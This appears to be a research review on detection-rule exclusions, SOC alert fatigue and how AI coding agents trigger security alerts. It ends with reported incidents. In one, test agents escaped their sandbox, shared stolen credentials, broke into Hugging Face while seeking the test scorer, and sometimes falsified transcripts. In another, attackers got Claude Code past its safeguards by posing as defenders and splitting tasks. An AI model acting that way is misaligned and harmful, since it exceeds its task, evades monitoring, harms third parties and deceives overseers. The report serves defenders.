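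The paper calls 86.7 per cent a lower bound, because its test can mistake the removal of one exclusion for the removal of another. But the test can also miss removals, because it counts one only when the rule's counts fall back to their level before the exclusion was added. If a rule gains exclusion A, then gains B and later loses A, the counts stay above that level and A appears to survive. Rules with any additions had about three on average, so this may well happen. It probably doesn't change the general result, because there were only 304 withdrawals in all.

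The study found no clear evidence that maintainers reconsider an exclusion sooner when no other rule covers the same kind of attack. Sigma rules are tagged with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and 84 of the 329 techniques in the study have only one rule. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89 per cent) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86 per cent) on rules with some backup. A comparison of the two survival curves gave p = 0.49, so chance could easily explain the difference.

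Dhananjeyan and U conclude that persistence doesn't depend on whether a rule has a backup. That is a little too strong, because the smaller group had only eight removals, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, there is no sign that maintainers give these exclusions extra attention. Their explanation is that analysts usually reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing in the case that somebody would need to reconsider. This fits the data, but the study didn't test it.

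### Do rules become narrower overall?

Long and Evans studied 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and from Splunk's public Security Content collection. In both collections, the detection logic of about 56 per cent of rules had changed. To find out why, they gave each pair of successive versions to GPT-5, which labelled the change as wider coverage, fewer false positives, a mixture, or unclear.

By these labels, 29.8 per cent of the Sigma rules whose logic changed moved back and forth between widening and narrowing, as did 26.2 per cent of the Splunk rules whose logic changed. The Sigma figure is equivalent to about 17 per cent of all Sigma rules. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the rule text, and they may not match what a maintainer intended. Long and Evans checked them mainly for consistency.

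Rules can alternate between being widened and narrowed while their exclusions pile up, because a maintainer who widens a rule normally adds something new for it to detect and leaves the old exclusions alone. Sometimes one edit both widens a rule and adds an exclusion. For example, a Sigma rule against renamed system tools identifies a program by the original name stored inside it, and excludes programs that still use their normal file name. When maintainers added the newer version of PowerShell to the list of tools, they had to add its normal file name to the exclusions too.

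Widening rules was also a more common aim than reducing false positives in Sigma, at 41 per cent of the labelled revisions against 30 per cent. Dhananjeyan and U show that exclusions accumulate, but this does not establish their claim that "detection rules narrow over time", because a rule with more exclusions may still catch more than it did when it was new.

### The case for exclusions

A maintainer with a noisy rule has few good alternatives to adding an exclusion. Removing the harmless software that triggers the rule is rarely the maintainer's decision. A more precise rule takes time to write and test, and may be impossible if the log record contains nothing that separates harmless use from misuse. Lowering the severity leaves the same number of alerts, and deleting the rule gives up everything it detects. An exclusion takes minutes and leaves the rule working everywhere else. Dhananjeyan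 and U accept this and don't criticise any individual decision.

Exclusions are also a sensible response to noise that starts long after a rule was written. The median Sigma rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion. Long and Evans describe how a Splunk rule for PowerShell launched by remote-management processes stayed unchanged for ten quarters before its maintainers excluded a Microsoft software-deployment client. Coding agents are a similar case, since most of the rules they trigger are older than the agents.

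An exclusion that lasts for years may still be correct. Defender still gets upgrades, and Roth's filter still prevents the false alerts they would cause. Neither study observed computers running the rules, so their results don't show how many of the surviving exclusions are mistakes. Many depend on properties that an intruder could imitate, and Dhananjeyan and U suggest first reviewing those that are also broad, which make up about one in eight of the file-path entries they classified.

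Some exclusions have lasted longer than their authors intended. The rule with 27 exclusions detects a step that ransomware often takes before encrypting files, and since October 2022 it has excluded every program in Windows' standard folders for installed software. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exclusion with the particular programs they run, such as backup software. The public version has not changed in three and a half years, so any organisation that uses it without reading the comment inherits the broad exclusion.

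Other exclusions never appear in a rule's history. Microsoft recommends keeping exceptions in a separate list that several rules can share, so that analysts can add to it without editing any rule. Sigma has had separate filter files since 2024. Kaspersky's *Exclusions in a Sigma rule* explains that customers can't see the conditions of the Sigma rules the company supplies and can only add exclusions to them. Companies could therefore have far more exclusions than the public record suggests, and these may last for a longer or shorter time than public ones.

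### Exclusions that name AI agents

Nobody seems to have counted the exclusions for AI agents in the Sigma, Elastic and Splunk collections. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) lists 23 fixes to existing rules, most of which add or widen a filter. The fixes name ordinary software such as Microsoft Office and the package manager Chocolatey, but no AI agents. Maintainers may have added exclusions for agents since April.

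Several public rules name agents to raise alerts rather than to exclude them. One from Elastic lists Claude, Cursor, Codex and others by process name and rates endpoint alerts from them, or from programs they start, as "critical". If most of those alerts are harmless, as they were in Fishbein's review, this rating will waste a lot of analysts' time. Elastic's *Update v8.19.27* adds a rule for agents started with their permission checks switched off. Poudel (2026), in *PowerShell Enumeration of Claude Code Chat History*, treats the agent as a possible victim, since attackers search its saved conversations for passwords and keys.

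At least one Elastic rule, *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, has an exclusion for an agent. The rule detects changes to the files from which Claude Desktop starts a virtual machine, so it has to ignore Claude Desktop's own updates. The exclusion applies only when both the program's name and its normal installation path match. In its guide, Elastic advises teams to correct the path if an update sets off the rule, rather than exclude the program by name alone.

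Users of security products have written broader exclusions. *FP*, a post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes a high-priority rule against disguised PowerShell commands that fires whenever Claude Code checks which versions of Python a laptop has. The team excluded any command line containing the name of a temporary file that Claude Code creates. It considered also requiring the agent's installation path but decided the file name was enough. By the post's account, every PowerShell command from Claude Code contains that file name, so the rule no longer fires on any of them, including any that are disguised. The post calls the exclusion tight, but it is limited only in that it applies to one rule.

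Security Arsenal (2026) published a Sigma-format rule for two Windows tools that manage saved passwords, with a filter that excludes cases where Cursor or Claude Code started them. One of the tools is cmdkey, which Sophos would keep flagging even when an agent runs it. The filter may miss cases it is meant to exclude, because it looks for claude-code.exe, while the Rapid7 post gives the program's name as claude.exe. It also checks only the immediate parent process, and agents often run commands through a shell.

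### What to write an exclusion on

HawkinsOperations, a practitioner's site, describes changing an analyst's view in Splunk to exclude the entire family of processes that Codex starts. The practitioner first checked that the program came from a known package, that it started other programs in the documented way, and that nothing nearby suggested an intrusion. These are good checks, but the last covers only activity up to that day, and the exclusion also hides whatever Codex does afterwards.

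A security sensor can sometimes identify the agent more directly. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the agent's name, which the sensor determines when a session starts, and for the session's working folder. A team could use these to exclude one agent in one project without relying on the parent process.

| Exclusion written on | What the rule then ignores |
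|---|---|
| Name of the parent program | Anything the rule covers that a program of that name starts directly |
| Program name and installation path | The same, but only for the copy installed in the expected place |
| Text that the agent adds to each command | Anything the rule covers that the agent runs in that way |
| Everything the agent starts, in every rule | All of the agent's activity, including actions nobody has thought of yet |
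| Agent's name and project folder | Anything the rule covers in that agent's sessions in that folder |
| Agent and one specific harmless command | That command only |

The last choice is usually the best when it's possible. In the Rapid7 case, it would mean excluding Claude Code's search for Python and nothing else it does in PowerShell. This exclusion needs more upkeep, because an update to the agent may change the command's wording. The broad choices need little upkeep but lose more recall. In the invented company, they would cut recall by half if half of the misuse ran through agents.

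An exclusion for Claude Code is safer as a local exception for the machines with permission to run it than as a change to the public rule. Elastic's *Tune detection rules* recommends changing a rule that is too broad for any environment and using an exception for safe activity specific to one organisation. Agents now run in many organisations, but some employers ban them and others allow them only on developers' laptops. A public exclusion would stop the rule from alerting on Claude Code even on machines where it isn't allowed.

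Teams can also stop the alert without allowing the action. In *Cortex XDR*, a question on Palo Alto Networks' customer forum, a user wants to hide the alerts from an AI agent's PowerShell activity while the software continues to block that activity. Blocking the activity limits the damage if the agent is misused, but analysts would no longer see the blocked attempts, and the agent may keep failing at its work.

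### Expiry dates, owners and review triggers

Dhananjeyan and U propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. They also suggest warning maintainers before they narrow the only rule for a technique, and checking how broad an exclusion is before accepting it. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a practitioner's guide, already includes an expiry date for temporary exclusions in its checklist and lists who should approve a change.

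Reviewing every exclusion once a year looks manageable. About 1,400 of the Sigma exclusions in the survival analysis are still in force, so the whole project would have about 27 to review each week, and most companies would have far fewer. The reviewer also has to know why each exclusion exists, which is harder. A named owner and a recorded reason both help. If the exclusion is for an agent, the record should also include the agent's version, what it was permitted to do and which machines had it.

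Automatic expiry also has a drawback. If an exclusion for a coding agent lapses overnight on 1,000 laptops, the unwanted alerts return the next morning, and the team will probably restore the exclusion without reviewing it. It would be better to keep recording the excluded matches without sending them to analysts. The reviewer could then read a sample of them, which also addresses the problem that excluded actions otherwise leave nothing to prompt a review.

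Reviewing exclusions only on set dates is too slow for software that changes as often as coding agents do. If an exclusion depends on how an agent behaves, the team should also review it when the agent gets a major update, a new add-on or wider permissions. A sudden rise in excluded matches per laptop should prompt a review too, because it can indicate an unannounced change in behaviour.

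## Interviews and workload measurements on alert fatigue

Maintainers often add an exclusion because analysts stop reading a rule's alerts carefully once nearly all of them are false. Security teams call this alert fatigue, but many also use the term for a queue that is too long. The two problems are different, since a small team may leave half of its alerts unread and still judge the other half well.

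### Measuring fatigue

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, define alert fatigue with three quantities:

```
uninvestigated rate = alerts with no decision / all alerts
false positive rate = benign alerts the analyst calls malicious / all benign alerts
loss of quality     = accuracy at start of shift − accuracy at time t
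```

By their definition, a security operations centre (SOC) has alert fatigue when at least one of these measures exceeds a limit suited to that SOC. Only the loss of quality measure compares analysts' judgement early and late in a shift. The rate of uninvestigated alerts can be high just because the team is understaffed.

The definition leaves out slower decisions, which a SOC can measure as the time from opening an alert to closing it. It also misses alerts that analysts close unread, because closing an alert counts as a decision. An analyst who closes 500 unread alerts at once therefore lowers the uninvestigated rate. Very short reading times would reveal this, although an experienced analyst may need only a few seconds for a familiar alert.

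Erbacher allowed each analyst 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, the ten false alerts a day from the invented company's browser-password rule would take an analyst 50 minutes, and ten such rules would fill more than an eight-hour shift.

### What "99% false positives" meant

The best-known figure on alert fatigue comes from Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*. They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people, including analysts, engineers and managers, at seven SOCs, usually for about an hour each. Five of the SOCs were in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Five of the seven monitored other organisations' networks for a fee.

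In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one respondent saying one in 100 and another saying 50 in 200.

The 99 per cent in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one person's estimate. A lead analyst at a British security company told the interviewers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. The researchers caution that most of these false positives were not software errors.

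An incident responder in Bulgaria distinguished false alarms from what he called benign triggers. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the rule matches what its author intended, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one SOC received a flood of correct alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many of its customers knowingly ran. The same SOC also had false alarms from a customer that sold a kind of drop-down table. Each sale set off an alert for an attack on a database, because "drop table" is also a database command.

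The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may explain why studies disagree. The SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. If they didn't count benign triggers as false positives, they could have been as busy as the lead analyst who gave the 99 per cent figure. The study also found that managers and analysts disagreed about problems in their SOCs, so answers about false positives may depend on the interviewee's role.

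Analysts also face pressures besides fatigue. An engineer at one of the outsourced SOCs said most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported a lot of them to be safe. An overloaded analyst in that position may pass on too many alerts instead of closing them unread.

The interviewees described what they believe they do. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, and one SOC chose to have several employees interviewed together, which may have made them less frank. The researchers say their findings need checking elsewhere.

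### Agents mostly cause benign triggers

Most of the harmless agent activity that Sophos described fits the responder's definition of a benign trigger. The browser add-on did decrypt saved passwords, and Codex did try to download a file with certutil, so each rule correctly detected the act it was written for, even though the act had a harmless purpose.

Some of Fishbein's examples were false alarms, such as the Claude Desktop installer that triggered a ransomware rule. His 94 per cent "noise" includes both false alarms and benign triggers, and he doesn't say how many of each. Benign triggers are probably the larger group, since agents use the same system tools as intruders.

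A more accurate pattern can remove a false alarm, but to dismiss a benign trigger, the analyst usually has to find a fact that isn't in the alert, such as what the developer asked the agent to do. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem with an ordinary program. His team investigated a huge rise in network traffic, which the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. An outsourced SOC is even less likely to hear that a customer's developers have started using Cursor.

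### The workload at one research centre

Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing centre in Illinois received an average of 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and 24,965 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. The widely quoted range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day comes from these two averages. The earlier figure includes a wave of scanning by infected devices, and the centre had improved its rules by the later period.

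The published breakdown by cause covers only the later period:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01 per cent therefore represents 1,114 alerts. A single break-in through the misconfigured database caused 1,101 of them. Applying the percentage to all 115.6 million alerts from both periods would wrongly give about 11,600.

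More than a third of the benign triggers were notices that the monitoring software had failed to write a log, which have little in common with an agent decrypting passwords. Another 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre had hired to test its security. These are closer to the agent problem because the testers did what attackers do but had permission.

Finding innocent explanations for the alerts took a lot of manual work. Two of the centre's analysts went through them category by category and listed the machines that had a good reason to trigger them, but nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test program that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented. Agents that employees install without telling anyone will also trigger alerts that analysts can't easily explain.

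A system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses handled 45 per cent of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine analysts. Even if all nine had spent eight hours on alerts every day, they would have had only 19 seconds for each one, so they can't have read every alert separately. Yang and colleagues measured the analysts' workload but not their fatigue, and didn't record how many alerts anyone opened or how long decisions took.

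### Experiments on rare true alerts

To find out whether false alerts make people less vigilant, an experimenter has to vary the share of false alerts and keep everything else the same. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes such an experiment, in which 51 people each judged 50 simulated alerts. Each alert flagged a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins, and participants decided whether to escalate it. Half of the alerts were false for 25 participants, and 86 per cent were false for the other 26.

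On average, 75 per cent of participants judged an alert correctly in the first group and 76 per cent in the second. These similar scores don't prove that the groups were equally vigilant, because their mixes of alerts differed. A participant who dismissed every alert would have scored 50 per cent in the first group and 86 per cent in the second.

Participants in the second group didn't dismiss every alert. They averaged about 12 mistakes each, and only seven of their alerts were true, so at least five of the mistakes must have come from escalating false alerts.

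*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) covers the same comparison and includes precision among its measures. Precision wouldn't settle the question either, because it depends on the proportion of alerts that are true. A participant who correctly judged three quarters of the true alerts and three quarters of the false ones would have a precision of 75 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. Recall and the time taken are better signs of fatigue.

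The experiment was also much easier than a working day. The median participant finished in under 16 minutes, and even in the harder group one alert in seven was true. After agents arrive, only one in 250 alerts from the invented company's browser-password rule would be true.

Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, a thesis on the same experiment. They suggest that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like, so abnormal activity stands out. That could work when false alarms look different from attacks, but with agents, analysts may instead learn that password decryption is normal.

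Sawyer and Hancock tested much rarer attacks in an experiment where participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare things the prevalence effect. Kaspersky points out in a blog post that the sample was only 33 students.

This is the most direct evidence that a low share of true cases can itself cause misses. It doesn't show that a large number of alerts also causes misses, and looking for attacks among ordinary emails is different from checking alerts raised by software.

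A correct decision may also rest on weak reasoning. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83 per cent of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. If they were relying on how such alarms usually turn out, they could do well until an attack triggered an alarm that looked like a familiar harmless one.

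### What low-severity alerts contain

Teams that can't read every alert usually start with the most severe. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) describes a set of more than 25 million alerts in which Intezer's software also investigated the less severe ones. Nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents began as alerts with a low or "informational" severity. Schonberg estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year therefore misses about 50 real threats in that time. He is a product marketing manager at Intezer, which sells automatic alert triage.

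By the same figure, about 99 per cent of incidents began with higher-severity alerts, so reading those first worked fairly well. The estimate also implies a very broad definition of an incident. If 50 threats are 1 per cent of the total, this typical organisation has around 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or 14 a day. By comparison, the supercomputing centre recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years. Many of Intezer's incidents are probably much smaller events, such as a malicious email that reached an inbox.

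To decide whether low-severity alerts are worth reading, a team needs to know what share of them are real incidents. This differs from the share of incidents that begin as low-severity alerts. Schonberg writes that, for alerts from individual computers, nearly 2 per cent of incidents began as low-severity alerts and 1.9 per cent of low-severity alerts were real incidents. Both figures can be true only if there were about as many incidents as low-severity alerts, so he may have confused the two shares.

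If about one in 53 low-severity alerts (1.9 per cent) is a real incident, a team should read them whenever missing an incident is more than about 52 times as bad as reading a false alert. A team can't use the other figure to make this decision without a count of the alerts.

A team that skips low-severity alerts is following a policy, and a well-rested analyst following the same policy would miss the same incidents, so none of this is evidence of fatigue.

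### Does fatigue cause missed attacks?

The usual example of alert fatigue is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. Target's $1.6 million detection system raised an alarm about the malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. Alert fatigue could explain that scepticism, but the failure to act could also have come from poor communication between the two offices or an unclear division of responsibility.

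Yang and colleagues' data contain some evidence against the claim. Of the 11 successful attacks on the centre's list, the team found every one that had set off a relevant network alert. On the day of one attack, 22 of nearly 164,000 alerts were relevant, and the team still found the attack.

This can't rule out fatigue, because an attack that nobody noticed wouldn't be on the list. Some of the unexplained alerts could have come from such an attack. The team also missed five scanning alerts that the attacker's address set off in the month before the database break-in. But there were so many scanning alerts that a fresh analyst would probably have ignored those five too.

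Delays also have other causes. In the database case, the first alert came at 3.44 a.m. and an analyst recognised the attack at 7.11 a.m. The centre discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside those hours. A small night shift seems to explain this.

Vendors' surveys provide larger numbers but weaker evidence about causes. According to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*, the security company Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 professionals. They reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, and said 63 per cent went unaddressed. Teams still spent 2.5 hours a day on triage, and 69 per cent of respondents worried every week that a real threat was hidden among the alerts. That last figure doesn't measure how many attacks were missed, and Vectra AI sells a product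 meant to reduce alert fatigue.

Estimates of the false positive rate also differ too much to be measuring the same thing. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that puts it at 46 per cent of all alerts, less than half of the lead analyst's 99 per cent. A survey of 307 practitioners, cited in Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, attributes 66 per cent of false positives to vendor-supplied rules, which, if correct, means many analysts are reading alerts from rules they didn't write.

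Reviews of the research find little testing in real workplaces. Only a few of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey tested a system in a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues report that tired analysts silence whole groups of alerts and skim by severity, but their evidence for lower decision quality comes mainly from practitioners' reports and Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, criticise the field for relying heavily on proprietary data, which outsiders can't check.

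Alert fatigue could therefore plausibly cause missed attacks, and the email experiment supports one part of the explanation. But none of these studies shows that analysts in a working SOC miss more attacks because they receive more false alerts.

None of them asked analysts about alerts triggered by AI agents either. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed analysts before coding agents were common, and Vectra AI asked about AI only as an assistant in the SOC.

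A company could test the effect by planting simulated misuse among its alerts. It could randomly assign some analysts to a queue that includes agents' alerts and others to a queue without them, then compare how many planted cases each group catches and how quickly. Real misuse is too rare for this comparison. The invented company's rule produces one true alert every 25 days, so collecting enough real cases would take years.

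## Reported cases of misuse by agents and how they were noticed

Planted misuse can measure how much analysts catch, but only real incidents show how people notice misuse that nobody expected. The best-documented incident is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about it in August, and Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators published their own.

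The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They got onto the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and went to Hugging Face for material about the test.

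*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through Artifactory and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. No hostile person directed the agents, so they were exceeding their task. However, Hugging Face initially saw only an unknown attacker.

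### Other people's credentials

OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same Artifactory login, so the login alone didn't show which agent was using it. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn this login into administrator access. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. After breaking in, the agents also collected credentials from Hugging Face's own servers, including keys to its private network and cloud accounts.

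These credentials were valid, so a rule that looks for failed logins would have missed their successful use. Where they were used was more revealing, because an outside machine was using credentials that belonged to an internal one. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends a rule to detect this and describes it as simple and low in noise. That seems reasonable for a server, since there is little reason for its credentials to be used from another machine.

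Sources disagree about another possible clue. Kaspersky says the intruder registered 181 devices with a single key and set off no alert. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent used the key to join a network that already had 181 devices. A rule that counts registrations could catch someone registering 181 devices, but probably not an agent joining an existing network.

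Some of the agents' actions would be very unusual for a human user. They left notes for one another in a store meant for software packages, and a script on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI's responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. But the alerts OpenAI describes came from more familiar warning signs.

### Three alerts inside OpenAI

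The first alert came on 27 June, less than 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open network connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue.

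OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Scanning for a way in may have looked normal during a test of hacking ability, where a port-sweep rule probably fires often on permitted work. The alert was correct and the responders found its source, but they didn't treat the activity as misuse.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the server unavailable. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the server. The takeover had happened nine days earlier. The outage seems to have led to its discovery, so an agent that used the server less might have kept its access for longer.

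OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the known routes into it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC. A team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet in late May, and the on-call responders had found the message board in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or didn't grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

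The third alert came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. It flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions, made during later activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Between the alert and 17.37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys.

OpenAI describes the activity behind the June and 19 July alerts but doesn't identify the rules or say how often they fire on harmless work. Without those details, other companies can't tell whether the same rules would be useful to them.

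### What Hugging Face's software noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to software that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. The connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face doesn't name a rule or give the time of the first signal.

The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this hadn't happened reliably before.

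Outside accounts differ on what went wrong. Kaspersky says the software detected the attack but failed to get anyone's attention, and that staff had ignored several days of blocked requests. Safe Security's *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not* says the system combined the signals correctly but classified the result as routine. Noze says the system did not correlate the signals, and that the alerts' severity should have been raised but wasn't. The accounts are compatible if the software linked some of the signals but rated the result too low to get anyone's attention. In that case, better detection rules alone would not have helped much.

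The number of actions also made the intrusion hard to follow. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The company says the few successful actions were hidden among thousands of failures. By noze's count, 44 per cent of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

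Kaspersky sees the failures as an opportunity for detection, because legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of failed logins on four systems within ten minutes. A rule for such bursts should work well on a server with one narrow job. It may raise more false alarms on developers' laptops, since harmless agents also keep trying after a block, as Codex did with its Python installer.

Elastic has matched its existing rules to the stages of the intrusion, but this doesn't show that analysts would have acted on them in time. Hugging Face's tools also produced signals.

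### How two investigations became one

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The 19 July alert led OpenAI to files that the agents had stored with another company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

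Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did, and OpenAI had records of which agents were running and why. Records could be divided the same way when a company uses a contracted agent. The contract could name the person at each firm who must answer questions about suspicious activity and set a deadline for answering.

According to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a third-party threat-intelligence service also found evidence in two public repositories where the agent had stored files. The service catalogued 544 objects, uploaded in less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, including the agent's tools and some of the stolen files.

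### What later log reviews added

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. It relied partly on logs recovered from an outside testing service that the agents had taken over, so Hugging Face's own records would have been less complete. Noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic.

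OpenAI's report also describes earlier misuse. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI mentions no alert about the tokens and has found no evidence that these events were connected to the July intrusion.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, including the agents' written reasoning, which security logs don't normally contain. The reasoning gave evidence of the agents' motives, which an alert about a stolen credential can't establish. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions.

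Transcripts can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two statements may concern different records. Either way, a reviewer should compare an agent's transcript with logs that the agent can't change.

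Wijk and colleagues had too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of their work, so the account of how OpenAI handled its alerts relies largely on information from OpenAI.

### Detection by the model's provider

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a deliberate attack from how customers were using its models. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators worked through Claude accounts, and the agent collected passwords on the victims' systems and used them to gain further access.

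The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't name the test or threshold. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It is unclear whether the victims' security software detected anything.

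At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. No person could work that fast, but ordinary coding agents also work faster than people, so speed is better evidence of an agent than of harm. The provider can read the instructions and see one customer target many organisations, while each victim sees only the part of the campaign on its own network.

Providers have a base-rate problem too, because professional testers and incident responders send many of the same requests as attackers. In a statement of 30 June 2026 quoted by The Stack, Anthropic said it had deliberately set its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are "likely benign".

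Such false alarms hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. No provider monitors a model run this way, so providers would not detect an intruder who did the same.

OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face, had switched off its usual cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had monitored models' written reasoning mainly during internal coding, not research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

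That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for and gave no false alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues say the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 100 harmless runs, 20,000 harmless runs would produce 200 false alerts, which would take 100 hours to check at half an hour each. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, so false alarms would also interrupt research.

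### How long discovery took

The time between misuse and discovery depends on whose discovery is counted. The table uses the date an organisation understood that it was dealing with misuse, which may be much later than the first alert.

| Misuse | Began | Understood | By whom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Up to 2.4 days |
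| The same intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Non-public files opened on a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |

An agent first obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04.38 UTC on 11 July. The company's security team cut off access on 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14.14 that day. The misuse was discovered within two and a half days, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrative control across several clusters. A responder who read the alerts the next morning could already have been too late to prevent this.

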